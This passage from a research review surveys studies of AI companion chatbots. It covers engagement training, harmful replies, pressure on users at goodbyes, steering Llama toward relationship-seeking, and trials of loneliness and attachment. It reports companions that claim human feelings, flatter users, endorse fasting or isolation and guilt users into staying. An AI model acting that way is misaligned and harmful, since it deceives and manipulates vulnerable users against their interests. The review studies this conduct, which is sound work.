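Besides writing a character's description, which doesn't change the model's weights, a company can train the model on how users react. Replika lets users give a message a thumbs-down, and any app can count how long people keep writing after a given kind of reply. Either measure could replace the human rankings in RLHF. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) gives XiaoIce as an example of a companion chatbot whose developers explicitly optimised it for engagement. Researchers outside Replika and Character.AI have mostly had to work from the characters' replies, which do not show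 whether a habit comes from the description or from the training.

Users may also rate a reply badly because it is good for them. In one Reddit post, a user described telling a companion called Riku some good news. Riku thanked the user and said they should also meet real people and tell them the news, which left the user "in shock". *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected this post and others, 248,830 in all, from seven Reddit communities. A language model picked out 8,207 interactions and inferred one role for the companion in each. The companion was a friend in 36 per cent, a romantic partner in 31, a coach in 13 and a therapist in 5. Support was the most common kind of conversation in every role, including the romantic ones.

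Agarwal and colleagues also used the model to look for signs of addiction in the posts. It flagged disruption to daily life most often in interactions with coaches (25 per cent) and guardians (19 per cent). But these figures depend on the model's reading of the posts and cover only people who chose to post. Most of the data came from Replika's forum, and the researchers took only popular posts from the large Character.AI forum.

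### Affection and claims of feeling

Replika companions have said that they no longer feel like an AI, and have pretended to be pregnant. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports these examples from conversation screenshots that 10,149 users posted on Replika's Reddit forum between March 2017 and March 2023. Software turned the screenshots into 35,390 excerpts. Two researchers coded 2,000 of them by hand for harmful behaviour by the companion, and GPT-4o coded the rest using their definitions.

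The study classed 29.3 per cent of the excerpts as harmful. That figure may be somewhat high even for this collection, because human coders labelled 454 of their 2,000 excerpts (23 per cent) harmful, while GPT-4o labelled nearly 30 per cent of the remainder harmful. False or misleading statements made up 18.7 per cent of the harmful cases. This category combines claims of human experience with factual errors, such as a companion's statement that the French Open is a golf tournament, so the study gives no separate rate for claims of human experience.

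Ordinary assistants encourage attachment too. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) built *INTIMA*, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) of 368 prompts covering 31 behaviours they took from psychological theory and users' accounts. They gave the prompts to four general-purpose models, Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4, and classed each response as reinforcing companionship, maintaining a boundary or neutral. All four models reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries, though they differed in which kinds of boundary they kept.

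INTIMA gives every model the same prompts, which makes models easy to compare, but it leaves out the description, memory and months of shared history that distinguish a companion from an assistant. It also relied on one model to judge each response. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) applied INTIMA's measures to conversations in which simulated users disclose personal matters, and used three models as judges. The three judges each gave a different rating in only about 1.6 per cent of judgements, but models can make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't replace asking people.

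### Sexual and aggressive role play

Zhang and colleagues found that sexual misconduct was the second most common type of harmful behaviour, after misinformation. It made up 16.3 per cent of harmful cases, or a little under 5 per cent of all excerpts. The category covers advances that continued after the user had objected, sexual talk involving minors, and remarks that made light of unethical sexual practices. Some of the users who complained had thought of Replika as just a friend. Luka removed erotic role play from Replika in early 2023, then restored it for some users a month later.

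Physical aggression made up 8 per cent of harmful cases and mostly occurred in role play, where users and companions wrote actions between asterisks. One user wrote that he fell to the ground, and the companion responded by shooting him in the head. Other companions ignored or dismissed the user's feelings (13.2 per cent), tried to control the user (6.2 per cent), or said they had been unfaithful (3 per cent). When one user asked whether to leave work early, the companion said yes, because the user wanted to spend more time with it.

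Zhang and colleagues also classify the companion's role in the harm by who started it and how directly the companion took part. A companion that insults someone unprompted is a perpetrator, and one that brings up drugs and makes them sound appealing is an instigator. If the user starts the harm, a companion that joins in is a facilitator, and one that merely approves or fails to object is an enabler. Zhang and colleagues do not report how common each role is. Those figures would be useful because a companion that follows a user's lead calls for different remedies from one that starts the harm.

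These percentages don't measure how often companions give harmful replies in ordinary use. People post screenshots that are shocking or funny, and some had deliberately provoked the replies. In one popular challenge on the forum, users gave their companions virtual weapons to see what would happen. Other users may have kept their worst conversations private. The material is also old, since the collection stops about four months after ChatGPT came out.

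### Going along with harmful plans

*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) avoided the selection problem by using simulated users. The audit used nine fictional people: two each with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress and an eating disorder, and one man from the incel community, an online subculture known for its hostility to women. Language models drafted the descriptions, and a clinical psychologist chose among them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played each person. As a check, it filled in psychological questionnaires in character, and both characters with anxiety scored 20 out of 21 on a standard anxiety scale.

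Each simulated user first spent about 40 exchanges getting to know a Replika boyfriend or girlfriend, because an app may behave differently once it has some history with a user. Nine scenarios followed, each lasting up to 15 turns. Four suited the user's condition, and five, such as handing over bank details or bringing a knife into sexual role play, were the same for everyone. GPT-5 labelled the resulting 1,674 exchanges.

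Replika supported or echoed the user in 90.9 per cent of its replies, changed the direction of the conversation in 3.3 per cent, and refused or set a boundary in 1.4 per cent. The first figure is the closest these studies come to a measured rate of flattery, although much of the support was harmless. A separate classifier labelled the main emotion in each reply as curiosity in 39.8 per cent of cases and caring in 20.7 per cent. Anger and annoyance each accounted for less than 1 per cent.

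GPT-5 judged 15.2 per cent of Replika's replies harmful, and nearly all of these were supportive in tone. When a simulated user announced a dangerous plan and Replika responded supportively, the reply was harmful 71.8 per cent of the time. One user with an eating disorder asked for help eating nothing the next day. The companion praised the user's self-awareness and promised to help them stick to the plan.

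The rate of harmful replies varied widely between scenarios. It was 62.5 per cent when users with eating disorders planned to make up for a meal with extreme exercise, 56.2 per cent when traumatised users described drinking every night to cope, and 46.9 per cent when depressed users wanted to withdraw from their friends. One harmful reply to the depressed users was "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." None of the replies to active thoughts of suicide or in the four anxiety scenarios were harmful. Replika seems to have responded better when the danger was explicit than when it sounded like self-discipline or devotion, but each rate is based on only about 30 replies.

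Juneja and Lomidze repeated the test on Character.AI with two fairly neutral characters, a boyfriend and a girlfriend. They avoided characters with names like "Toxic Girlfriend", which would have raised the rate of harm. Even so, 35.7 per cent of the 1,586 replies were harmful.

These overall rates are rough. GPT-5's safety labels matched human labels in 86.8 per cent of 250 exchanges, but if about 15 per cent of replies are harmful, a labeller who called every reply harmless would be right about 85 per cent of the time. The rates also depend on the choice of scenarios. The knife scenario produced nearly a third of Replika's harmful replies, so leaving it out would have lowered the overall rate considerably. The contrast between support and boundary-setting is more convincing because it is so large and appears in most scenarios.

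### When a model plays the user

Simulated users let researchers test dangerous conversations without putting anyone at risk, but they also change the conversation. Juneja and Lomidze chose Gemini to play the users partly because it kept playing distressed people without breaking off to refuse or recommend a helpline. A second copy of Gemini checked each line before it went to Replika and sent back about a quarter of them to be rewritten because they strayed from the character description or the scenario.

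In one logged case, the incel character was supposed to be upset about a friend's private messages, but had begun to argue about whether there was any point in coping or adapting. The checker prompted the model to return to the betrayal and express anger. A real man might have talked himself out of his anger by then or ended the conversation, but the simulated man kept returning to the dangerous subject. This gave the companion more chances to fail and little credit for calming him down.

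A subtler problem is that a user played by a model may write like a character in a drama, with every feeling spelled out, and the companion may respond with more drama if its model continues whatever kind of text it is given. Real users can also push a companion harder than the simulation did, because they have months to learn which phrasing gets the answer they want, while the audit allowed each scenario 15 turns. The promise to support a day without food is evidence about how Replika behaves, but because the user was simulated, it doesn't show what a person would do after such a reply.

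### Pressure to stay

Saying goodbye makes a cleaner test because the user has stated what he wants. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three collections of real conversations, the share that included a goodbye ranged from 11.5 to 23.2 per cent, and it was higher among longer conversations.

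For the main audit, GPT-4o wrote four friendly messages to a companion, and the researchers then sent a goodbye from a fixed list, such as "I think I'll log off now." They did this 200 times with each of six apps, and two of the researchers checked the replies for attempts to keep the user by emotional pressure. They found such attempts in 59 per cent of replies from PolyBuzz, 57 per cent from Talkie, 31 per cent from Replika, 26.5 per cent from Character.AI and 13.5 per cent from Chai, an average of 37.4 per cent across the five. They found none in replies from the sixth app, Flourish, which promotes wellbeing. None of the goodbyes came from real users who were leaving, although the paper's abstract calls them "real farewells".

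The most common tactic, used in 34 per cent of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Companions also said or implied that they would be hurt (21 per cent), demanded an answer (20 per cent), hinted at something worth staying for (16 per cent), or held the user back, for instance by grabbing an arm in role play (13 per cent). Every conversation was new and only a few messages long, so the pressure can't have depended on a long relationship, and the audit does not show how companions respond to goodbyes after years of use.

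De Freitas and colleagues tested whether this pressure keeps people chatting. They had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion running on GPT-4, and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with one of six prepared replies, chosen at random. After a plain farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed another 16 seconds. When Jessie said she wanted to say one more thing before they went, they sent an average of 3.60 messages and stayed 98 seconds. The other four tactics averaged between 0.93 and 1.59 messages.

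Because the replies were assigned at random, they caused the difference. Part of the difference is almost inevitable, since someone who hears that there is one more thing will naturally ask what it is. Participants reported more curiosity after this hook. Anger helped explain the extra messages after all the tactics, but enjoyment explained none of them. In about three quarters of 250 conversations where people kept writing after a manipulative reply, they said again that they wanted to leave. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the hook worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen.

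On the four-level scale, extra messages are behaviour inside the simulation. Sending them took participants a minute or so of paid time. In a further experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the goodbyes and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 74 when the companion grabbed the user's arm, 70 when it begged the user not to leave, 46 after a plain farewell and 43 after the hook. These are stated intentions about an imaginary app, but they suggest that people hardly resented the tactic that kept users longest.

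### A familiar story or a trained habit

Companions may cling because clinging fits the story the model is continuing. Suppose a companion named Mira hates being alone, and a user who has been affectionate is now leaving. In fiction, a woman in that position often asks the man to stay. The user may also supply some of the plot. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who worried about what would become of his companion if he ever stopped talking to her. She had told him she would be alone. A model that continues this story will write a companion who fears abandonment, even if it was never trained to keep users online.

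Alternatively, training may have rewarded whatever keeps people talking, including replies that delay a goodbye. Such training might also produce the router described earlier. Knox and colleagues list both training text and engagement targets among the possible causes of harmful traits in companions, and present them as hypotheses to test. De Freitas and colleagues leave open why companions delay goodbyes.

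Flourish produced none of these responses, but this doesn't clearly support the second explanation, because a wellness companion also has a different character description, one that doesn't call for pleading. Commercial motives alone don't easily explain the range among the other five apps, from 13.5 to 59 per cent, since all five make money from engaged users. On the apps with many characters, popularity may affect the rate even without any training. The researchers picked at random from the popular characters that PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI displayed, and users may prefer dramatic ones.

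The mix of tactics fits the story explanation better. Hinting at one more thing to say kept people longest and did not make them want to quit more, so training for engagement ought to favour it. Yet it appeared in only 16 per cent of the manipulative replies, less than half as often as complaints about leaving too soon, which kept people for less than half as long. The comparison is imperfect, because the experiment tested one sentence per tactic on paid strangers. Crude training might also reward attempts to keep users talking in general without finding the most effective tactic.

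Harassment and infidelity by companion characters seem more like behavior copied from bad fiction than ways to keep users. Training for engagement could still explain them, because anger made users write more, and a company that rewarded message counts could end up training its companions to annoy people.

A company could tell these explanations apart by taking all the text the model had been given by the moment of the goodbye and having the model continue it many times, both with the weights from before training on user reactions and with the weights from after. If Mira pleads equally often in both, the story is enough to explain the pleading. If she pleads more after the training, the cause could still be exposure to many clingy conversations rather than the reward. To check this, the company could train another copy on the same conversations with the ratings shuffled, so that the reward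 no longer favours any particular behaviour.

Outsiders can't run that test without the model's weights, but they can change the character. For example, a researcher could write a Character.AI night nurse who wants her patient to sleep. If the model is only continuing the story, she should say good night. If she keeps asking him questions instead, and the same description on a model with no engagement training produces a nurse who ends the conversation, the story can't fully explain her behavior.

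## A month with a model steered to seek a relationship

The audits of companion apps measured what the characters write, mostly to simulated users or over a few minutes. Measuring how a warmer character affects people requires a longer trial that randomly assigns them to different levels of warmth. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) report such a trial in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, in which 2,026 British adults talked to a language model every weekday for four weeks. Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI.

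The researchers varied relationship-seeking, which is behaviour that invites a social bond with the user. A relationship-seeking model jokes, expresses emotion, claims experiences of its own, reveals more about itself over time and signals that it cares how the user is doing. If a user mentions a bad day at work, it might say that it is sorry and has had days like that too. A relationship-avoiding model might instead list ways to manage stress.

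### Five versions of one model

Writing a warm character into a model's prompt makes the model warmer, but users can reverse this by asking it to be less warm. Kirk and colleagues tested this with simulated users who asked the model, partway through a conversation, to behave more like a close friend or more like a tool. When the warmth came from the prompt, asking for less of it lowered the model's relationship-seeking score by about 4 points on a ten-point scale. In a trial that relied on prompting, participants could therefore have undone their own random assignment.

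The same requests had much less effect on a model steered with a vector, moving the score by less than a quarter of a point on average. That test used a vector strength of 1.5, but the trial never went above 1, so participants may have had somewhat more influence than the test suggests.

Instead of averaging the model's activity over two kinds of text, Kirk and colleagues trained their vector. Three language models wrote about 5,500 test cases that paired a relationship-seeking answer with a relationship-avoiding one. For a question q, a warm reply w and a cold reply c, training adjusted the vector v to reduce

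−log σ( dβ · [ log( p(w | q, dv) / p(w | q) ) − log( p(c | q, dv) / p(c | q) ) ] )

Here p(w | q) is the ordinary model's probability of giving the warm reply, and p(w | q, dv) is that probability after adding d times the vector to the model's internal activity. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, β is a constant set to 0.1, and d is +1 or −1 at random. The quantity falls if adding the vector (d = +1) makes the warm reply more likely and the cold one less likely, or if subtracting it (d = −1) does the opposite. Training therefore produces one vector that can shift the model's replies in either direction. The method is adapted from direct preference optimization, but it changes only the vector, not the model's weights.

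The researchers then added λ times this vector to the activity at layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.1-70B, an open model. They set λ to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At 0 the model is unchanged, at 1 it is warmest, and at −1 it is coldest and most formal. In a separate check with 297 people, perceived relationship-seeking rose linearly with λ, while the coherence of the replies barely changed.

As well as making the model warmer, the vector made it more sycophantic, raising its score on a sycophancy test from 36.9 per cent at a λ of −1.5 to 88.6 per cent at 1.5. The warm versions in the trial were therefore probably also more flattering, and the trial can't show how much of their effect came from flattery.

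### Who talked to which version

Each participant talked to the same version for five to ten minutes a day for a month. Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned whether the chats were about emotional and personal matters or UK policy debates, and whether the model could see the participant's earlier chats. This made twenty combinations, with about a hundred people in each. Of those who started, 89 per cent finished.

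A second study, with 1,506 people from the same pool, offered a single conversation at the start of the month and a questionnaire at the end. People were randomly assigned to a version of the model within each study, but not to the study itself, so comparisons between one conversation and a month of them are not randomised.

Most results compare the average of the two warm versions with the average of the two cold ones and leave out the unsteered model. A difference could therefore mean that warmth raised an outcome, that coldness lowered it, or both. Unless stated otherwise, differences are in points on scales from 0 to 100.

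### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish between liking, the pleasure someone gets from an experience, and wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave a cigarette that he will hardly enjoy. Kirk and colleagues asked whether a relationship-seeking model could also separate wanting from liking in its users.

After every conversation, participants rated how engaging and likeable the model was. The warm versions led on engagement by 11 points after the first conversation and by 4 after the twentieth. Their ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, or only about 3 points over nineteen sessions, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 per session. Slightly more than half of the narrowing therefore came from people coming to like the cold model more. Participants found the warm and cold versions equally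 helpful throughout.

Companies that train assistants with RLHF usually rely on people's judgements of single answers or short exchanges, which is when warmth has its largest advantage. Developers who go by those judgements will overestimate how much users value warmth after a month, though users will probably still value it a little.

The main measure of wanting was a weekly rating of how sad participants felt when the conversations ended, which the paper calls separation distress. This rating averaged 6.04 points higher with the warm versions. People who talked to them also felt better understood, by 10.34 points, and were slightly more inclined to rely on the model and to tell it personal things. At the end of the month, they rated themselves 5.83 points more likely to seek companionship, social interaction or emotional support from AI in future, adjusted for their answers to the same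 question at the start. In the single-conversation study, the version people talked to made no difference to this rating a month later.

Over the four weeks, separation distress rose by an average of 1.92 points a week across all versions, while the feeling of being understood fell by 1.70 points a week. Both changes were faster with warmer versions. Kirk and colleagues see this as a sign of trouble, because in a healthy friendship the novelty fades while the sense of being understood deepens.

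The rise in distress came mainly from the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Until then, the end of a conversation had meant only a wait until the next one, but now it was more like a parting. The increase is therefore hard to interpret, because the same question no longer measured distress about the same thing. This does not affect the comparison between versions, since everyone faced the same loss of access.

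### One more person in twenty

Averages could hide people for whom liking and wanting moved in opposite directions. Kirk and colleagues therefore estimated each participant's trends in liking and separation distress, and grouped people by whether each rose or fell. Both rose for 44.8 per cent of participants and both fell for 19.1 per cent. Another 12.7 per cent liked the model more while their distress fell. The remaining 23.4 per cent became sadder about the conversations ending while liking the model less, a pattern the paper calls decoupled dependency.

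It was more common with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues express the difference as a number needed to harm, which epidemiologists use to describe how many people must be exposed to a risk for one more of them to be harmed:

number needed to harm = 1 / (share affected among the exposed − share affected in the comparison group)

For every 20 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed the pattern, a difference of 5 percentage points. Together with the odds ratio in the paper, this implies that about 26 per cent of people with a warm version showed the pattern, against about 21 per cent with a cold one. There was one additional case for every 28 people who had emotional conversations instead of political ones, and one for every 12 who had emotional conversations with a warm version instead of political conversations with a cold one.

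The word "harm" in this statistic's name is stronger than the evidence. Someone whose liking fell by one point while their sadness rose by two is put in the same category as someone who came to dread the end of the study. About a fifth of people who talked to a cold, formal model were also in this category, and it is unlikely that all of them had become dependent. In a further analysis that accounted for how far apart the two slopes were, there was still more separation in the companionship conditions, so the difference isn't just a product of how people were sorted.

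A weekly rating of sadness is also weak evidence that participants wanted the model's companionship. They were paid to come back every weekday, so their attendance does not show that they sought the model out. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, the summary of a talk by Gausen (2025), a researcher at the institute, describes "addiction-like patterns" in which people seek more AI companionship while enjoying it less. People in the trial only said that they were more likely to seek it.

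*A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) sets a stricter standard for attachment, requiring distress at separation, a bond that persists, efforts to stay close and a sense that the relationship matters. It recommends deployments long enough for the novelty to wear off, followed by a break in contact. Kirk and colleagues have good evidence on distress at separation but less on the other criteria. In *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, Dolan (2026) reports on a review of twelve studies of bonds with robots and chatbots. The review concluded that the studies do not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

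Outside experiments, some users have reacted strongly to losing a chatbot. Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026) describes an analysis by De Freitas and colleagues of 54,861 Reddit posts from before and after two chatbot updates. After Replika removed erotic role play, the share of negative posts on its forum rose from 13 to 38 per cent. When OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's model with the reportedly colder GPT-5 in August 2025, the share on the ChatGPT forum rose from 20 to 33 per cent. Some users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. These users were self-selected, but their posts make it more plausible that the sadness in the trial was a mild form of a real reaction to losing a chatbot.

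### Why moderate warmth had the largest effect

The warmest version was not the most popular. Kirk and colleagues drew a dose-response curve for each outcome, as a pharmacologist might for a drug, with λ as the dose. They fitted equations of the form

outcome = a + b₁λ + b₂λ² + b₃λ³

For likeability, engagement and attachment, b₁ was positive, while b₂ and b₃ were negative. The squared and cubed terms are small when λ is near zero, so the outcome rises at first as λ increases from zero, but these terms then grow faster than the linear one. With invented values of 8 for b₁, −5 for b₂ and −4 for b₃, the outcome peaks at a λ of 0.5, where it is 2.25 points higher than with the unsteered model. It is 1 point lower than with the unsteered model at a λ of 1, 4.75 lower at −0.5 and 9 lower at −1.

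In the invented numbers, the two warm versions together score 7.5 points more than the two cold ones, but nearly all of this gap comes from the cold versions scoring lower than the ordinary model. The moderately warm version alone scores 9.1 points more than the cold ones. A single average for warm against cold can therefore understate the effect of moderate warmth, and can make a dislike of coldness look like a preference for warmth.

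In the trial, too, engagement, attachment, the wish for future companionship and the tendency to see the model as a friend peaked at a steering strength of about 0.5. The trial tested only five strengths, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain. Kirk and colleagues compare the decline beyond it to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel when a robot looks almost human but not quite. A model that talks about its childhood or gushes over a stranger may put people off because they know it isn't human. The check with 297 people makes garbled replies an unlikely explanation for the decline, but the trial did not test what put people off.

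A relationship-seeking model differs in this respect from an addictive drug, where a larger dose generally means more dependence. But a company that tunes its model to what users like will tend to stop near the steering strength at which attachment is also highest.

Kirk and colleagues also measured relationship-seeking in existing models. They gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had GPT-4.1 score the responses on a ten-point scale. The scores rose by an average of 0.95 points a year. The median model from 2025 scored about the same as the steered Llama would at a λ of 0.27, roughly halfway between the unsteered version and the version with the largest effects.

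The prompts came from the team's own test set, and each model answered each prompt once, so the scores describe first replies, not how a model behaves after weeks with one user. The trend may not have continued, because companies can turn warmth down, as OpenAI reportedly did with GPT-5, or let users choose it, as OpenAI did soon afterwards with selectable tones.

### No gain in emotional or social health

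Before and after the month, participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact. The researchers combined these into one score for emotional health and another for social health. The difference between the warm and cold versions was −0.02 standard deviations for emotional health (95 per cent confidence interval −0.10 to 0.06) and 0.05 for social health (−0.04 to 0.13). These intervals are narrow, so the trial would probably have detected any effect larger than a small one.

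Warm versions lifted people's mood during the conversation by 2.89 points more than cold ones, though this advantage also shrank over the month. Surveying users' mood straight after a chat would have shown a benefit that did not appear in the questionnaires at the end of the month.

The subject of conversation made more difference to emotional health than the warmth of the model. People who spent the month discussing their feelings and personal lives ended it 0.09 standard deviations worse off than those who discussed policy. The comparison was randomised, but the effect is small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.037). To find out which subject was responsible, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people who had had only one conversation. The group that discussed policy was 0.16 standard deviations better off than these people, and the group that discussed feelings and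 personal lives was no worse off.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that people who had emotional conversations missed out on a benefit but were not directly harmed. That reading depends on a non-randomised comparison between the two studies, and it assumes that arguing about government policy every day is good for people's emotional health. That may be true, but the people who joined the longer study may also have differed in some way that adjusting for their initial health did not account for.

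Giving the model access to earlier chats had little effect on most outcomes, even though 84 per cent of participants given this version noticed that it was personalised. This is a little surprising, because companion apps promote memory as a central feature. One possible reason is that people can mistake warmth for memory. Participants rated the warm versions as more personalised even when those versions had no access to earlier chats.

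### Who responded most

People who already used AI heavily scored 11.4 points higher on separation distress than those who had rarely or never used it, and 19.9 points higher on the wish for future companionship. Religious participants and those from ethnic minorities also scored higher on several measures. Lonelier and more isolated people found the model less engaging, but wished more strongly for AI companionship afterwards.

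These differences are between existing groups of people rather than randomly assigned ones, and they appeared whichever version of the model people talked to. Kirk and colleagues ran 104 tests of whether particular groups reacted more strongly to the combination of a warm model and emotional conversation. None of the results was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The trial therefore doesn't support the idea that a warm character affects lonely people especially strongly, but with only about a hundred people in each combination of conditions, it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

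### Beliefs about AI in general

The clearest transfer in the trial was a change in people's beliefs. Those who had talked to a warm version rated their own model 14.48 points closer to a friend on a scale from tool to friend, though the average participant still placed it nearer to a tool. That rating was about the character they had talked to, but at the end of the month they also answered questions about AI systems in general. Compared with people who had used a cold version, they agreed more that AI seems conscious (by 11.01 points) and that it really is conscious and can feel emotions, pleasure and pain (by 4.93 points).

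Because Kirk and colleagues assigned the versions at random, the conversations caused this difference. It appeared only after repeated conversations; people who had talked to a warm version once showed no such shift a month later. Most participants still doubted that AI is conscious. But their views about AI as a whole differed depending on which version they had talked to, even though every version was the same underlying model with a vector added or subtracted at one layer. They apparently took the way one character talked as evidence about what kind of thing AI is.

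This is a belief stated afterwards, which is the second level on the four-level scale. It counts as transfer because it concerns the world outside the conversation, but nobody checked whether it lasted or affected what participants did. The wish for future companionship is also at the second level. To place it higher, the researchers would have needed to record which apps participants opened in the following months.

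The trial included one direct measure of behaviour. At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers running their model would be shut down, and let them either say goodbye to it or finish at once. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. About 44 per cent said goodbye. They reported average separation distress of 65.6, compared with 35.9 among those who did not, which suggests that the distress ratings measured something that also affected behaviour.

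Warmth had a less consistent effect on how often people said goodbye to the model. The rate was highest for the moderately warm version but also high for the coldest, and the overall difference between warm and cold versions was not statistically significant (p = 0.389). Kirk and colleagues suspect that people were curious how such a formal model would respond to a farewell. After saying goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8 per cent felt worse about it, compared with 2.0 to 3.5 per cent for the other versions.

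Only 28 per cent of people in the single-conversation study said goodbye. A month of contact may make people more likely to do so, but participants were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Even a sincere goodbye to the model was also part of the simulated relationship. It shows that some people treated the character as someone to whom they owed a goodbye, but not that they treated anyone else differently.

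The trial also collected data closer to the top of the scale. Each week, participants discussed with the model whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity, and also talked through moral dilemmas. The paper leaves the results for a separate manuscript.

### From a paid trial to a companion app

A month of short, paid sessions with Llama-3.1-70B differs from using a companion app in ways that could make the effects look larger or smaller. The model was much smaller than the leading systems even when the paper came out, and a better one might be more convincing. Users of companion apps also choose their character, can talk for hours and may return for years. But they can leave when they get bored, whereas these participants were paid to continue. Kirk and colleagues are unsure whether cold models would hold the attention of unpaid users.

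The sample represented the UK's adult population. A third of participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, but only 4 per cent did so daily. The average effect in such a group can be close to zero even if a few people benefit a good deal and a few are harmed, so the findings on emotional and social health don't establish the effects on a teenager in crisis or a widower who talks to a companion every night.

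The paper appeared as a preprint, and no journal version or independent replication is known. The researchers registered their main analyses in advance and published their code and data, which makes it less likely that they picked the most striking results.

The trial also had no group that went without AI, so it can't show whether a month with any version, warm or cold, left people better or worse off than a month with no chatbot. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to that comparison in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, where they had ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for two weeks.

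## Loneliness and contact with other people: trials of Replika and ChatGPT

In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI assistants became less lonely than a control group and had more contact with others. This would be expected if chatbots replace human company, as one standard account holds, because time is limited and someone who has already told a chatbot about a bad day has less reason to ring a friend. The other account is that chatbots supplement human company. They are available when friends are asleep, and they might encourage people to see others, for instance by cheering them up or helping them work out what to say.

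Having people give up AI assistants tests these accounts only roughly, because they lose much more than company. Someone who can no longer ask ChatGPT about a spreadsheet may have to ask a colleague, which is also social contact. Trials that give people a chatbot to talk to test the accounts more directly.

### Three weeks of Replika or word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play online word games such as Wordle. Both groups did this for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days and sent in time-stamped screenshots as proof. Word games are a good comparison because they also involve typing alone at a screen but offer no company. Of the 155 people who finished, 78 had used Replika and 77 had played the games.

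The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health, or how much they thought their daily task had helped or harmed their relationships. The 18-item social health questionnaire covered, for example, whether people were happy with their friendships and would have support in a crisis. These results are evidence against large effects in either direction, but a trial with groups of this size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations and could easily miss a smaller one.

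The Replika group did want company more than the word-game group after one week and after two, averaging about 1.95 on a five-point scale compared with just under 1.5. This was the one difference between the groups, and it had gone by day 21. The questions were about whether people wanted or needed someone to talk to, support or company "right now". A higher score could mean that Replika made people more interested in company, or that it left them feeling the lack of it, so the result is consistent with either account.

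Replika was not hard to give up. Four weeks after the trial, 14 of the 65 people in the Replika group said they were still using it, compared with 40 of the 65 in the word-game group who said they were still playing. The Replika group had used the app because researchers asked them to, and people who seek out a companion app may be slower to leave it.

### Seeing humanity in the chatbot

Guingrich and Graziano also asked whether Replika affected some people more than others. Within the Replika group, they measured anthropomorphism with 22 questions, such as whether Replika is conscious or can feel pain. People who scored higher tended to say that Replika had influenced their social life and relationships more (a correlation of 0.52), and to rate that influence as more helpful.

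To explain this pattern, the researchers used mediation analysis, a method for estimating how much of the link between two variables runs through a third. Here X is how much someone wanted company on day 1, M is anthropomorphism, and Y is how strongly they said Replika had influenced their relationships, whether for good or ill. The method fits two equations:

M = i₁ + aX

Y = i₂ + c′X + bM

Here, a is the rise in anthropomorphism for each extra point of wanting company, and b is the rise in reported influence for each extra point of anthropomorphism among people who wanted company equally. The product ab is the indirect effect of wanting company on reported influence through anthropomorphism, and c′ is the remaining effect. In the Replika group, a was 0.54 and b was 0.30, so someone who scored one point higher on wanting company would report 0.16 points more influence through anthropomorphism.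 The remaining effect was 0.13 and not statistically significant. Anthropomorphism thus accounted for about 57 per cent of the total effect, though the confidence interval for the indirect effect was wide, from 0.03 to 0.33.

This is weaker evidence than a difference between the randomly assigned groups. Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned who used Replika, but not who wanted company or who saw Replika as human. An enthusiastic person may rate the chatbot as both more human and more influential. Feeling helped by a chatbot may also lead people to see it as more human, rather than the reverse. The equations would give the same numbers in all these cases.

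Some of the anthropomorphism probably comes from the user. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 people who used AI companions talked to the same generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. Their views of their own companions strongly predicted their views of the chatbot, although it was not designed to resemble those companions.

The word-game group gives another reason for doubt. People who attributed more of a mind to the games also reported that the games had influenced their relationships more, and the coefficient (b = 0.31) was almost the same as for Replika. It seems unlikely that a game like Wordle changes friendships by seeming human. A general tendency to give high ratings would explain both results. The groups did differ in the first step, where wanting company predicted anthropomorphism of Replika but not of the games.

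The outcome is also only an opinion about Replika's influence. People who saw Replika as more human scored no differently on the social health questionnaire, which doesn't ask about Replika. A better test would randomly vary how human the chatbot seems. Kirk and colleagues came close to this. Their warmer chatbots made people more inclined to think AI is conscious but didn't change their social health.

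### Four weeks of ChatGPT

Researchers from MIT and OpenAI ran a larger trial, in which participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses data from 981 people. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine combinations of format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and topic (personal, non-personal or the participant's choice).

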